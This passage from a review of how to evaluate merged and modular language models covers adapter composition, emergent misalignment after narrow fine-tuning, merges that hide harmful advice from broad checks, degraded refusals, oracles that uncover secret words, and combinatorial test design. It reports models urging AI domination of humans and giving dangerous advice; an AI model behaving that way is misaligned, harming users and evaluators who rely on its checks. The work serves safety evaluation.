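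Chen and colleagues present this as a limitation, since a developer must know the form of the target task before training the adapters. For an evaluator, it is the clearest counterexample to premise 3 among these studies. The spouse adapter's training data doesn't include where the spouses live, and the residence adapter's doesn't include who is married to whom. Neither adapter alone could do much better than guessing on the two-step questions, but the combination answers up to 95% of them correctly.

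For harder mathematics, Chen and colleagues trained one adapter on templated word problems and another on versions with one extra condition, then tested the combination on 100 problems with two extra conditions. Averaging the adapters raised the accuracy of a general model with 1.5 billion weights from 5% to 10%, but lowered that of two specialised mathematics models from 47% to 24% and from 68% to 34%. Arrow did slightly worse than averaging in each case.

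An analysis of the smaller mathematics model suggests why. Alone, it used code in 12% of its answers. After it was averaged with adapters trained on solutions in ordinary language, it used none, and calculation errors rose from 29% to 56% of answers. Roughly the opposite may have happened on GSM-Hard, where a code adapter made the model more likely to use a program for arithmetic. With adapters trained on reusable programs, the smaller model scored at most 20%, compared with 18% for its base under the same prompt, and the larger one 40%, compared with 47%. Without scores for each adapter alone on these problems, it is unclear how much of the damage comes from combining them.

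### Whether the findings conflict

The positive and negative results mostly come from different tasks. In GSM-Hard, the prompt contains the whole problem, so both adapters can act on every word. In the spouse-and-residence test, one adapter depends on a name that only the other can supply. Chen and colleagues add that GSM-Hard changes only the numbers in familiar problems, while their own word problems change the structure.

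Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Interaction in Hypernetwork-based Continual Learning*, used questions that each needed two facts. They varied whether each fact came from the base model (Qwen3-8B), the prompt or a LoRA adapter. The adapter was produced by a hypernetwork, a network that reads a text and generates an adapter containing the text's facts.

The researchers also ran a control with a second chain of facts that used the same relations but different people. A model that just picks out a place in response to the word "residence" can succeed when only one place is available, but not when there are two.

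| Source of first fact | Source of second fact | Correct, one chain | Correct, two chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Prompt | 80.1% | 81.3% |
| Prompt | Base model | 83.0% | 63.2% |
| Base model | Adapter | 3.1% | 1.0% |
| Adapter | Base model | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Prompt | Adapter | 55.3% | 14.7% |
| Adapter | Prompt | 96.4% | 1.7% |

The fall from 96.4% to 1.7% shows that a shortcut can easily be mistaken for reasoning. When the base model supplied the first fact and the adapter the second, the model usually gave the correct intermediate name instead of the final answer. At least for adapters made this way, the model is therefore poor at combining facts in an adapter even with facts from pretraining.

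Familiar names help, but only once the adapters are trained to write out the steps. Without that training, the pair of one-step adapters failed on both real and invented names. After that training, Arrow reached 74–95% on real names but only 5–65% on invented ones. Mathematics and Python are also familiar to a base model, which may be one reason the GSM-Hard adapters combined more easily.

The role of learned strengths is less clear. On Llama-7B, CAT answered 21% of the two-step questions correctly, while averaging answered 3%. But CAT learned its strengths from half of the two-step questions, and the other half served as the test. According to the paper's formulas, averaging also combined the adapters' factors separately, which adds cross terms, while CAT added the products of each adapter's factors. Giving the residence adapter more weight may also have made the model name a place more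 often, which would produce more correct guesses. In a cleaner comparison on GSM-Hard, learned strengths beat fixed strengths of one half, though the benefit could come from a greater overall strength.

Modules are easier to chain when one outputs text that the next can read. Ge (2026), in *Agents unlock new capabilities through Switching LoRA Adapters as a Tool (SLAaaT)*, built tasks that need two skills in sequence. The model had to translate a data file into Fauxjson, a scrambled version of the data format JSON, and then write a program in Fauxthon, a scrambled version of Python, to process the file. The base model and each adapter alone solved none of the 50 tasks. Arrow and an adapter trained on both data sets also solved none.

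The model solved eight tasks when the adapter was switched according to the type of file it was writing. It solved four when it chose the adapter itself, but four is too few to distinguish clearly from zero in a single run.

Tests of the separate steps would have predicted fairly well the eight tasks the combination solved. With the same switching rule, the model solved 18 of 50 tasks when only the data format was scrambled and 30 of 50 when only the programming language was scrambled. If success on the two steps is independent, the model should solve 18/50 × 30/50, or about 11 of 50, when both are scrambled. The same calculation for the model's own choices predicts 22, far more than the four it solved. An evaluator who tested each adapter only on the whole task would have recorded zero for both and had no warning that the combination might work. Testing each adapter on its own step, with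 the other step in a familiar language, would have shown this.

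## What merging does to behaviour that was never trained for

Training a module for one task can unintentionally change how the model behaves elsewhere. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers, such as that AIs should enslave humans, to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. Other researchers have produced the same effect by training models on bad medical advice and risky financial advice.

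Untrained behaviour can also be useful. An activation oracle is a language model that reads another model's activations, the internal values it computes while processing text, and answers questions about them. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained oracles on tasks such as answering questions about a model's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a conversation. They then tested the oracles on models that had learned to play Taboo by hinting at a secret word without stating it. The oracles named some of the secret words, although none of their training tasks involved a model that was withholding information.

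An evaluator who tests a module only on its own task will miss behaviour of this kind. Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, measured how merging LoRA adapters affects both kinds of behaviour. They mixed two adapters' updates as (1 − λ)Δ₁ + λΔ₂, so raising λ gradually replaces the first adapter with the second.

### Merging a misaligned adapter

In one test, Zhou and Rodolà merged an adapter trained on bad medical advice with one trained on risky financial advice. Each adapter makes the model misaligned on general questions. They did this on two base models, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B, and had another language model judge the answers. For comparison, they merged a misaligned adapter with a benign one, rescaled to the same size.

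These are the percentages of broad misalignment that remained:

| Partner's share of the mix | Qwen, misaligned partner | Qwen, benign partner | Llama, misaligned partner | Llama, benign partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 89 | 78 | 92 | 77 |
| 20% | 91 | 62 | 86 | 45 |
| 30% | 83 | 37 | 88 | 19 |
| 40% | 96 | 10 | 83 | 5 |
| 50% | 95 | about 1 | 92 | 1 or less |

With a misaligned partner, 100% retention means that the merged model's rate of misaligned answers equals the weighted average of its parents' rates. If the parents gave misaligned answers to 30% and 20% of the questions, an equal mix with 95% retention would give them to about 24%. With a benign partner, 100% retention means that the merged model's rate equals the original adapter's.

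When both adapters in a merge were misaligned, between 83% and 96% of the misalignment remained at every ratio tested. Merging a misaligned adapter with a benign one in equal parts removed almost all of the broad misalignment.

The two misaligned adapters probably push the model in a similar direction. According to *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), researchers have found similar directions for misalignment in the activations of independently fine-tuned models, though it is unclear whether the same components produce them. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that some of these directions exist before the harmful training. Pushing the activations of a model without that training along them made it broadly misaligned. Blocking them during fine-tuning prevented broad misalignment, but the model also failed to learn the narrow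 task, so the test does not show whether broad misalignment can be prevented separately.

### The narrow harm lasts longer

Zhou and Rodolà also measured the harm the adapters were trained to do. They compared eight general questions with versions of the same questions set in the adapter's subject. For example, "How do I make a quick buck?" became a question from a financial advisor. For the medical adapter on Qwen, merging in a benign partner at a 40% share left 10% of the broad misalignment but 37% of the narrow harm.

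They repeated the comparison for four misaligned adapters at seven mixing ratios. The narrow harm survived significantly better than the broad misalignment in 22 of the 28 cases, and the reverse never happened. Most of the six unclear cases were at the ends of the range of ratios, where the merge had barely taken effect or had removed both behaviours. The result also held with two other partners on Llama, one trained on mathematics and one on retrieval.

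A merged model can pass a check for broad misalignment and still give dangerous advice. Suppose an adapter makes a model misaligned on 20% of general questions and 60% of medical ones. If merging leaves 10% of the general effect and 37% of the medical effect, the rates fall to 2% and 22%. An evaluator who asks 50 general questions then has a 36% chance of seeing no misaligned answers, even though 22% of medical answers are still harmful. Evaluators should therefore test a merged model on the subject of every module in it.

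Rescaling the partner adapters makes the gap easy to measure, but developers usually merge adapters at their natural sizes. The gap remained when Zhou and Rodolà merged the mathematics adapter this way. The retrieval adapter removed both behaviours at a share of only 10%, so some partners can eliminate the narrow harm as well.

The merging method changes how quickly the behaviours fade. Plain addition and DARE preserved the most, while TIES, which is meant to reduce interference, removed the most. When a benign partner made up 10% of a merge on Qwen, plain addition kept 85% of both behaviours, and TIES kept 48% of the broad misalignment and 66% of the narrow harm.

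### Whether averaging explains the pattern

One objection is that these results only reflect averaging, which preserves what both parents share and weakens what only one has. Zhou and Rodolà reply that mixing in a partner shrinks every part of the misaligned adapter by the same factor, yet its two behaviours fade at different rates. They conclude that the model encodes the two behaviours differently.

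Averaging can produce different rates without any such difference, because a test score need not fall in proportion to the underlying effect. Suppose that the log-odds of a misaligned answer are −6 in the base model. The medical adapter adds 9 on medical questions and 6 on general ones, the financial adapter adds 6 on both, and a benign adapter adds nothing. If every effect is proportional to the adapter's share and the effects add, the rates of misaligned answers are:

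| Mix | General questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Medical adapter alone | 50% | 95% |
| 60% medical, 40% benign | 8% | 35% |
| Half medical, half benign | 5% | 18% |
| Half medical, half financial | 50% | 82% |

In the second row, 17% of the broad misalignment remains, compared with 37% of the narrow harm. More of the narrow harm remains only because it started with a wider margin. In the last row, all of the broad misalignment remains because two half-strength effects add up to one at full strength. This invented example reproduces the main pattern of the misalignment results, although its effects add exactly on the log-odds scale.

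Zhou and Rodolà offer other evidence that the two behaviours are encoded differently. They deleted random parts of each misaligned adapter without merging it, and the narrow harm again survived better than the broad misalignment, in all 30 comparisons. With 60% of the entries kept, the adapters retained roughly 20% to 30% of the narrow harm and at most about 10% of the broad misalignment. Zhou and Rodolà interpret this as redundancy, meaning that the adapter stores the narrow behaviour in more than one place. But random deletion also weakens the adapter, so the narrow harm would also survive better if it started with a wider margin. The order never reversed when they varied the judge's cut-offs, but this does not show that the two behaviours started with equal margins. Measuring the log-odds of misaligned answers at each mixing ratio would be a more direct test.

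Adding percentages gives a much larger error here than the 7.8 points in the earlier example. Each misaligned adapter gives misaligned answers to 5% of general questions when mixed equally with a benign adapter, but the two misaligned adapters combined give misaligned answers to 50%.

### Hidden words that merged oracles miss

The activation oracles give a different result, because neither parent has much of the untrained ability. Zhou and Rodolà used one oracle trained to classify texts from their activations, one trained on questions about system prompts, and a third trained jointly on both tasks. They tested the oracles on Taboo models built on Qwen3-8B, counting only prompts on which the base model did not already reveal the secret word.

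| Oracle | Secret words found |
|---|---|
| Either single-task parent | at most 9.5% |
| Merges of the two parents | 6.2–12.6% |
| Joint training on both tasks | 23.7% |

The joint oracle scores higher than the sum of the parents' scores, which is at most 19%. The best merge reached 53% of the joint oracle's score on secret words, but 84% of its above-chance accuracy on classification. Zhou and Rodolà conclude that merging cannot create this kind of superadditive ability.

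Their explanation is geometric. Merging by weighted addition can only produce updates of the form αΔ₁ + βΔ₂, where Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the parents' updates. Suppose an update has three numbers, and one parent changes only the first while the other changes only the second. Suppose also that joint training produces (3, 4, 6.5). No choice of α and β can change the third number, so the closest merge is (3, 4, 0). It captures 3² + 4² = 25 of the joint update's squared length of 67.25, or 37%.

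For the real oracles, the closest weighted sum of the parents' updates captured 37% of the joint update on Qwen3-8B and 30% on Gemma-2-9B. Choosing separate weights for each adapted matrix raised this only to 40% and 33%. The parents' updates were nearly orthogonal, so they did not cancel each other out.

Zhou and Rodolà then tested the remainder, the part of the joint oracle that no weighted sum of the parents could reproduce. Added to the base model alone, it found none of the secret words. The closest weighted sum found 9.7% of them without the remainder, and this rose almost linearly to 23.7% as they added the remainder back. The joint oracle therefore needs the remainder to reach its full performance.

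The geometry is weaker evidence than it looks, because very different updates can produce the same behaviour. In *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) trained LoRA adapters on the same mathematics data with two random seeds. The two updates had a cosine of 0.07 to 0.36, depending on the learning rate, but they appeared to be functionally the same solution, and models part-way between them worked just as well. The share of one update that another captures is the square of their cosine, so each adapter's update failed to capture between 87% and more than 99% of the other's, although both had learned the same task.

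Other measurements vary widely. Adapters trained on one task with different seeds had a cosine of 0.026 in *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026) and 0.424 in *LoRA Superposition across Pretrained Models* (2026). Even at 0.424, rescaling one adapter's update cannot reproduce 82% of the other's. Much of this variation comes from the random starting values of the matrix A, which change little during training. To interpret the oracles' 63% to 70%, researchers could retrain one parent with a new seed and measure how much of its new update cannot be reproduced by combining the old parents' updates.

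The span argument proves only that no weighted sum of the parents equals the joint update. A weighted sum might still find as many secret words, since a different update could work equally well. The better evidence against this is that Zhou and Rodolà tried many merges and none scored above 12.6%.

The scores also depend on how the oracles were tested. Karvonen and colleagues raised the score of an oracle trained only on system-prompt questions from 4.4% to 21.6% by giving it the activations of one well-chosen token instead of the whole prompt. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) recovered 93% of secret words with an ordinary oracle while the Taboo model was giving hints. A parent's low score may therefore mean that the test failed to draw out its ability, in which case premise 1 of the argument from separate tests fails. Training data matter too, because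 the full oracle of Karvonen and colleagues also learned a third task, predicting nearby text. Zhou and Rodolà describe the joint oracle as trained on only the parents' two tasks, and the comparison with the parents is fair only if that description is correct.

For premise 3, the result is mildly reassuring. The best merge scored only 3.1 points above the limit for either parent, and choosing the best of many merges inflates that difference. But one failed combination does not show that merging can never produce new abilities. Together, the spouse and residence adapters answered questions that neither could answer alone. Attackers can also exploit merging. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) describes models that seem safe separately but, once merged, give harmful responses to up to 85.4% of test requests.

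### How far the misalignment results apply

Zhou and Rodolà merged only LoRA adapters, so their experiments do not show what happens when developers merge fully fine-tuned models. The experiments cover two families of adapters, on base models with 8 to 14 billion weights. The judge seems reliable because a second language model and a human annotator both agreed well with it, though the human checked only 62 answers.

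Broad misalignment also appears less reliably than the first results suggested. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tested 12 open models with several random seeds and found it consistently in only two. Larger models were more susceptible, so results from models with 14 billion weights may not hold for much larger ones. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that small changes in the training data can make the effect appear or disappear.

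A single misalignment rate can also hide differences in behaviour. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tracked eight kinds of misaligned behaviour and found that models with similar overall rates could differ greatly in how often they showed each kind. A merge that keeps 95% of its parents' average rate may therefore misbehave in different ways from either parent.

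### Refusal after merging with a safer model

Fine-tuning on harmless data can also make a model refuse fewer harmful requests. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that 84 of 138 such fine-tunes raised compliance with harmful requests by at least 10 percentage points. Reduced refusal is different from broad misalignment. Betley and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code became broadly misaligned but usually still refused openly harmful requests, so a good refusal score cannot rule out broad misalignment. They also found that models trained to comply with harmful requests did not become broadly misaligned.

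The simplest remedy is to average the fine-tuned model with the safer model it came from. As in the financial merges, this applies the new task vector at reduced strength. Farn, Su and colleagues tested it on four tasks and models with 1.5 to 9 billion weights in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2024). Averaging often brought harmful compliance close to its level before fine-tuning while keeping or improving the new skill. They tested direct harmful requests but not jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals.

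Averaging with a less safe model has the opposite effect. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025), merging instruction-tuned models with their pretrained bases lowered their safety scores on a test of toxic text. Scores for hazardous knowledge hardly changed, so merging here affected the models' behaviour more than their knowledge.

Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, merge only the layers where fine-tuning seems to have damaged safety. For each layer, they subtract the weights of the pretrained model from those of its safety-trained version to get a matrix V, which shows what safety training changed. They multiply the new adapter's update, Δ, by VVᵀ/‖V‖, where ‖V‖ is the overall size of V. This emphasises the part of Δ that lies in the directions safety training changed most. If the cosine between the result and Δ is below a threshold, usually between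 0.6 and 0.8, the layer counts as unsafe. They then replace its update with

αΔ + (1 − α)Δₛ,

where Δₛ comes from an adapter trained to answer harmful requests safely. The other layers keep their updates unchanged.

These are the results, in per cent, for models fine-tuned on GSM8K. Harmful responses are those to DirectHarm, a set of harmful requests.

| Model | Harmful, original | Harmful, fine-tuned | Harmful, merged | GSM8K, fine-tuned | GSM8K, merged |
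|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.0 | 27.8 | 7.5 | 27.4 | 27.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.3 | 28.3 | 8.8 | 78.2 | 78.5 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 18.2 | 25.3 | 8.2 | 70.1 | 72.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 14.2 | 22.1 | 10.1 | 77.0 | 78.4 |

Three of the four merged models gave fewer harmful responses than the originals, and none lost more than half a point in mathematics. Choosing layers by how far their weights had moved, instead of by the cosine, worked much worse. On Llama-3.1, it cut the mathematics score to 42.1% and left 17.4% of responses harmful. The main results may look somewhat better than they should, because Djuhera and colleagues also used GSM8K and DirectHarm to find the best threshold for Qwen-2.

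A merged model can also refuse well but lose a finer safety skill. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned all the weights of one copy of Gemma-3-1B, a small model, to refuse harmful requests, and those of another copy to grade how harmful a medical request was on a four-point scale. Models merged by four different methods still refused 81% to 85% of jailbreak prompts, compared with 88% for the refusal model alone. Grading accuracy fell from 77% to at most 12.9%, below the 25% expected from guessing.

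The two task vectors were nearly orthogonal, with a cosine of 0.011, but the refusal vector was four to five times as large in every layer. Choudhary and colleagues attribute the loss of grading to this difference in size. They retrained the refusal model on a smaller data set to shrink its vector. With one merging method, the merged model then graded 20% of requests correctly, but its refusals fell to 29.2%. With the other three methods, it still graded no more than 10.5% correctly, so size may not be the whole explanation. Earlier merges had damaged refusals while keeping other skills, which suggests that merging does not always spare the safety module. An evaluator who measured only refusals would have missed the loss of grading.

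## How many configurations an evaluator must test

A model with n on/off modules has 2ⁿ configurations. An evaluator has to test all of them unless they make an assumption about how modules combine that lets them predict the results for some configurations from the results for others. Without such an assumption, the last of a twenty-module model's 1,048,576 configurations may fail even if all the others have passed.

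### Behaviour as a sum of interactions

An evaluator can write the score of any configuration as a sum of terms, one for each group of active modules. With three modules on, the sum is

f(A, B and C) = e₀ + e(A) + e(B) + e(C) + e(AB) + e(AC) + e(BC) + e(ABC).

Here e₀ is the base model's score, e(A) is the change that A makes alone, and e(AB) is the interaction of A and B. The last term, e(ABC), is the score minus the other seven terms. If C is off, every term that contains C disappears.

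The science scores from *Merge to Learn*, where Morrison and colleagues merged three task vectors, cover all eight configurations and therefore determine every term:

| Term | Points |
|---|---|
| No vectors | 27.8 |
| Science | +7.0 |
| Safety | −2.2 |
| Coding | −2.9 |
| Science and safety | −1.0 |
| Science and coding | +0.2 |
| Safety and coding | −3.9 |
| All three | +1.6 |
| Total, the measured score with all three | 26.6 |

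The first four terms give the additive prediction of 29.7, which is 3.1 points too high. Including the pairs lowers it to 25.0, which is 1.6 points too low. This halves the error, but one merge without error margins is little evidence about other merges.

This expansion has 2ⁿ terms, as many as there are configurations, so it can fit any set of scores without assuming anything about the model. An evaluator can run fewer tests by assuming some terms are zero. If groups of three or more modules never interact, only 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 terms remain.

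| Aim | Assumption | 4 modules | 10 modules | 20 modules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check every configuration | None | 16 | 1,024 | 1,048,576 |
| Predict every score | Effects add | 5 | 11 | 21 |
| Predict every score | Modules interact only in pairs | 11 | 56 | 211 |
| Predict every score | Modules interact only in pairs and triples | 15 | 176 | 1,351 |
| Detect a failure | Some on/off pattern of two modules always causes it | 5 | 6 | 8 |
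| Show with 95% confidence that under 1% of configurations fail | The tests are a random sample | 16 (all) | at most 300 | 300 |

### Detecting a failure that two modules cause

Software engineers have long used small sets of tests that cover every combination of a few settings. According to *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026), researchers have recently applied this approach to large language models.

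A set of tests has two-way coverage if every on/off pattern of every two modules occurs in at least one test. For modules A and B, the patterns are both on, only A on, only B on, and both off. Serra, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints*, give the smallest number of tests that achieves this for n on/off switches. It is the smallest N for which

n ≤ C(N − 1, ⌈N/2⌉),

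where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a, and ⌈N/2⌉ is N/2 rounded up. Four tests are enough for C(3, 2) = 3 modules, five for C(4, 3) = 4, six for C(5, 3) = 10, seven for 15 and eight for 35.

These five tests cover four modules:

| Test | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | on | on | on | on |
| 2 | on | off | off | off |
| 3 | off | on | off | off |
| 4 | off | off | on | off |
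| 5 | off | off | off | on |

Modules A and B are both on in test 1. Test 2 has A without B, test 3 has B without A, and tests 4 and 5 have neither. The five tests also cover all four on/off combinations of every other pair. Roland and colleagues evaluated six configurations of GRAM that include these five, so their evaluation already had complete two-way coverage.

For ten modules, the evaluator again starts with a test that has everything on, then adds five more. Each module is on in a different pair of those five tests, and there are exactly ten such pairs. Because any two modules have different pairs, each is on in at least one test where the other is off. Two modules are on in at most four of the five tests between them, so both are off in at least one. For twenty modules, the evaluator adds seven tests to the first one and turns each module on in a different set of three.

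A small number of tests can cover every pair of modules because each test checks many pairs at once. Twenty modules form 190 pairs, and each pair has four possible on/off patterns, for a total of 760. Every test covers 190 of these patterns, one for each pair.

The guarantee holds only if the pattern causes the failure whatever the other modules do. Suppose A and B together produce a harmful answer, but only when C, a safety module, is off. The only test above with both A and B on also has C on, so all five tests pass. The evaluator needs three-way coverage to be sure of finding this failure.

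A simple calculation gives an upper bound on the number of tests needed for higher coverage. Suppose the evaluator chooses N configurations by tossing a coin to decide whether each module is on or off. A given on/off pattern of three modules has a one-in-eight chance of occurring in each configuration, so the probability that it occurs in none of them is (7/8)^N. Twenty modules have 1,140 groups of three with eight patterns each, or 9,120 patterns. The expected number of missing patterns is 9,120 × (7/8)^N, which falls below 1 at N = 69, so some set of 69 tests must include every pattern. The same calculation gives 175 tests for four-way coverage and 935 for six-way coverage, although the best sets are smaller than these bounds.

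If a twenty-module configuration fails, any of its 190 pairs could be responsible, and the evaluator needs further tests to find out which. The evaluator also can't use the test that turns every module on if the developer forbids some combinations, such as virology with cybersecurity. Serra and colleagues explain that such restrictions make finding the smallest set of tests NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case quickly, though their faster approximate method often finds the smallest set.

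### Why predicting scores takes more tests

Eight passing tests show that every pattern of two modules has occurred in at least one configuration that passed, but not how much any pair changes the score. To measure that, the evaluator has to solve for the terms of the expansion. Each measured score provides one equation, so 211 unknown terms require at least 211 scores.

It also matters which 211 configurations the evaluator tests. The obvious choice is the base model, every module alone and every pair. If modules interact only in pairs, the score with all twenty on is then

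(sum of the 190 pair scores) − 18 × (sum of the 20 single scores) + 171 × (base score).

The large multipliers also magnify any random error in the scores. If each score has an independent error of 1 point, the prediction's error with 20 modules is √(190 + 20 × 18² + 171²), or about 190 points, which makes the prediction useless on a test scored from 0 to 100. With ten modules the error is 45 points, and with four it is 5.6. Asking the same questions in every configuration removes some of the error, but not the part caused by a model answering the same question differently from one run to the next.

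The evaluator can avoid most of this by testing configurations of many sizes and running more tests than there are unknown terms. Each score then provides information about many terms, and fewer predictions fall far outside the tested range.

If an evaluator wrongly assumes that some interaction terms are zero, choosing better tests does not remove the resulting error. For example, twenty modules form 1,140 groups of three. If each group's interaction changed the score by only 0.05 points, all in the same direction, together they would change the score with all twenty modules on by 57 points.

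### Random sampling

Random sampling needs no assumption about how modules interact. If 1% of configurations fail, the chance that 300 random ones all pass is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. If all 300 pass, an evaluator can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of configurations fail. At an hour each, the tests take less than two weeks.

But 1% of a million configurations is 10,000, and passing all 300 tests doesn't rule out that many bad ones. If only one configuration is bad, the evaluator has to test 950,000 of the million to have a 95% chance of finding it.

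Random tests are good at finding failures that depend on few modules. A failure that occurs whenever six particular modules are on affects one configuration in 64, and 300 random tests miss it less than 1% of the time. If ten modules must be on, it affects one in 1,024, and the tests miss it 75% of the time.

Choosing configurations uniformly can also produce a sample very unlike actual use. In a random configuration of twenty modules, about ten are on. Only 1,351 configurations, or 0.13%, have three or fewer on, and a sample of 300 will probably contain none of them. If most customers use one, two or three modules, the evaluator should sample from the configurations that customers choose. The bound then applies to the share of use that goes wrong. It offers little protection against someone who can deliberately search for a bad configuration.

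### Whether few factors cause most failures

The smallest test sets depend on the assumption that no failure requires more than a few modules. The best evidence for assumptions like this comes from ordinary software. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) analysed 329 error reports from a large NASA data system to find how many conditions had to hold at once for a failure to occur, and compared them with earlier studies of other software.

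Of 342 reports on recalled medical devices, 109 had enough detail to count the conditions that triggered the failure. Testing all pairs of settings would have revealed 97% of those flaws, and the most complex one needed four conditions. In early versions of the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions caused more than 70% of failures, and no failure needed more than six. Testing pairs was less effective for the planning software on NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft. It exposed more than 80% of bugs in two categories, but only about half of the bugs in the engine and the interface.

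Kuhn and colleagues concluded that covering every combination of four to six settings could be nearly as good as exhaustive testing for this kind of software. NIST, the US standards agency, calls the pattern the interaction rule on its page *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, and adds that there is no guarantee of finding every defect.

Error reports may exaggerate the pattern, because they include only failures that someone encountered. A failure that requires ten on/off switches to be in particular positions occurs in only one of 1,024 random settings, so it might never be reported. NIST partly answers this objection by citing several studies in which four-way to six-way coverage found every fault that exhaustive testing found.

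A more serious doubt is whether the rule applies to neural networks. A faulty line of code usually depends on only a few variables, so a few conditions can trigger it. A network adds up many small contributions and can fail when the total crosses a threshold. Suppose a model answers a question with a margin of +10.5, and each of twenty modules lowers the margin by 1. The answer is right with any ten modules on and wrong with any eleven. Even complete six-way coverage can miss this failure, because no group of fewer than eleven modules causes it. But the modules' effects on the margin are exactly additive, so an evaluator who recorded the margins could predict the failure from 21 tests.

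A model can therefore satisfy an assumption about what triggers failures without satisfying an assumption about which terms of the expansion are zero, or the reverse. The six-module merges that Zhu tried to repair resemble this example.

Kuhn and colleagues also warned that their approach may be less effective for software that depends on sequences of events. A language model generates each token based on the ones before it. In a long conversation or a task with many steps, a failure may depend on a sequence that no list of module settings describes.

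#### Evidence from changes to inputs

The closest evidence on neural networks comes from combining changes to a model's inputs, not its modules. *M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) tested four models on 1,500 questions about images. It used five kinds of change to the image, such as blur, and five to the wording, such as typing errors, each at four strengths. Every question had 40 versions with one change and 400 that combined an image change with a text change.

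The model Qwen2.5-VL correctly answered 540 questions in their original form and in all 40 versions with one change. It failed at least one combination of changes on 28.7% of these questions, although it failed only 0.5% of the combined tests. Qwen3-VL failed at least one combination on 25.8% of the questions it had answered correctly both in their original form and with each single change. When the researchers reran the failed tests on the two models, about 90% failed again, so most of the failures were not random errors.

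Wan and Wang then simulated an evaluator who could test only 25 combinations for each question. These are the percentages of vulnerable questions that each approach found:

| Choice of 25 combinations | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 43 | 44 |
| Two-way coverage | 53 | 57 |
| Strongest changes first | 65 | 68 |
| Order learned from failures of the other three models | 80 | 80 |

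Two-way coverage missed more than 40% of the vulnerable questions. The four factors were the kind and strength of the image change and the kind and strength of the text change. The tests covered every pair of these factors, but many failures depended on all four. In one case, a slight blur and a mild spelling distortion were harmless separately, but together they changed the answer from "black" to "brown".

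Every test combined exactly two changes, so this doesn't show that failures need many simultaneous changes. It does show that the count depends on what an evaluator treats as a factor. Two-way coverage includes every pair in full when modules are only on or off, but the same problem can arise when modules can be set to different strengths. The order learned from other models suggests a practical remedy of starting with combinations that failed in earlier versions.

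*TESTIFAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026) tests whether results with one or two changes predict results with more, using four image models and one text model. In the main experiment, each of three changes has six settings from 0 (absent) to 5, which gives 216 combinations. One combination has no changes, 15 have one, 75 have two and 125 have three. The paper trains a predictor on the 91 combinations with at most two changes and uses it to predict the results for the other 125.

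A simple starting point is to assume that the changes act independently, so the accuracies under each one multiply. If a model keeps 90% accuracy under one change, 80% under another and 70% under a third, it should score 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or 50.4%, under all three. An evaluator can measure the scores for pairs of changes and test statistically whether they differ from the rule's predictions by more than chance would explain. A match for every pair makes the rule more plausible for larger groups but doesn't prove it.

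The trained predictor does not require the changes to have independent effects. Arif and colleagues report an error below 7% when they average over groups of configurations. More than 90% of the individual errors were within 10 percentage points, a figure that includes combinations used in training. When all three changes were set to 3 or higher, the average error reached 10.9 points on one task.

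These results support predicting average accuracy from small combinations. They give weaker support for predicting dangerous capabilities, where the most extreme configuration matters more than the average. The experiments also combined at most four changes at once, far fewer than twenty modules.

#### Coverage and random failures

*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Cody, Lanus and colleagues, 2022) defines coverage as the share of valid combinations of t settings that occur in a set of tests. The test with all twenty modules on contains 190 of the 760 pairs of settings, so its two-way coverage is 25%.

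Machine learning models don't always fail consistently, so one test of a combination may not be enough. Suppose a pair of modules gives a harmful answer to 1% of prompts. An evaluator who sends 100 prompts to one configuration has a 37% chance of seeing no harmful answer. To reduce that chance to 5%, the evaluator needs about 300 prompts per configuration, or 2,400 for the eight tests that cover twenty modules.

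Researchers disagree about whether coverage predicts errors. In reply to critics who said it doesn't, Cody and colleagues trained a network to recognise upright handwritten digits and tested it on rotated ones. They described each image by four factors and counted the pairs of factor values in the training images that no longer occurred after rotation. As the rotation increased from 0 to 90 degrees, the share of missing pairs rose from 0 to 28% and accuracy fell from 99% to 17%. But when they left out one factor, the relationship disappeared. High coverage is therefore useful only if the evaluator has chosen factors that affect the errors.

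### Strengths, prompt formats and new versions

Real models have more settings than a list of on/off modules. If each of twenty modules can have m different strengths when it is on, testing the base model, every single module and every pair at every strength takes

1 + 20m + 190m²

tests. This gives 211 tests for one strength, 1,771 for three and 15,571 for nine. An evaluator who expects the effects to change smoothly with strength can test fewer values and estimate those in between, but this adds another assumption.

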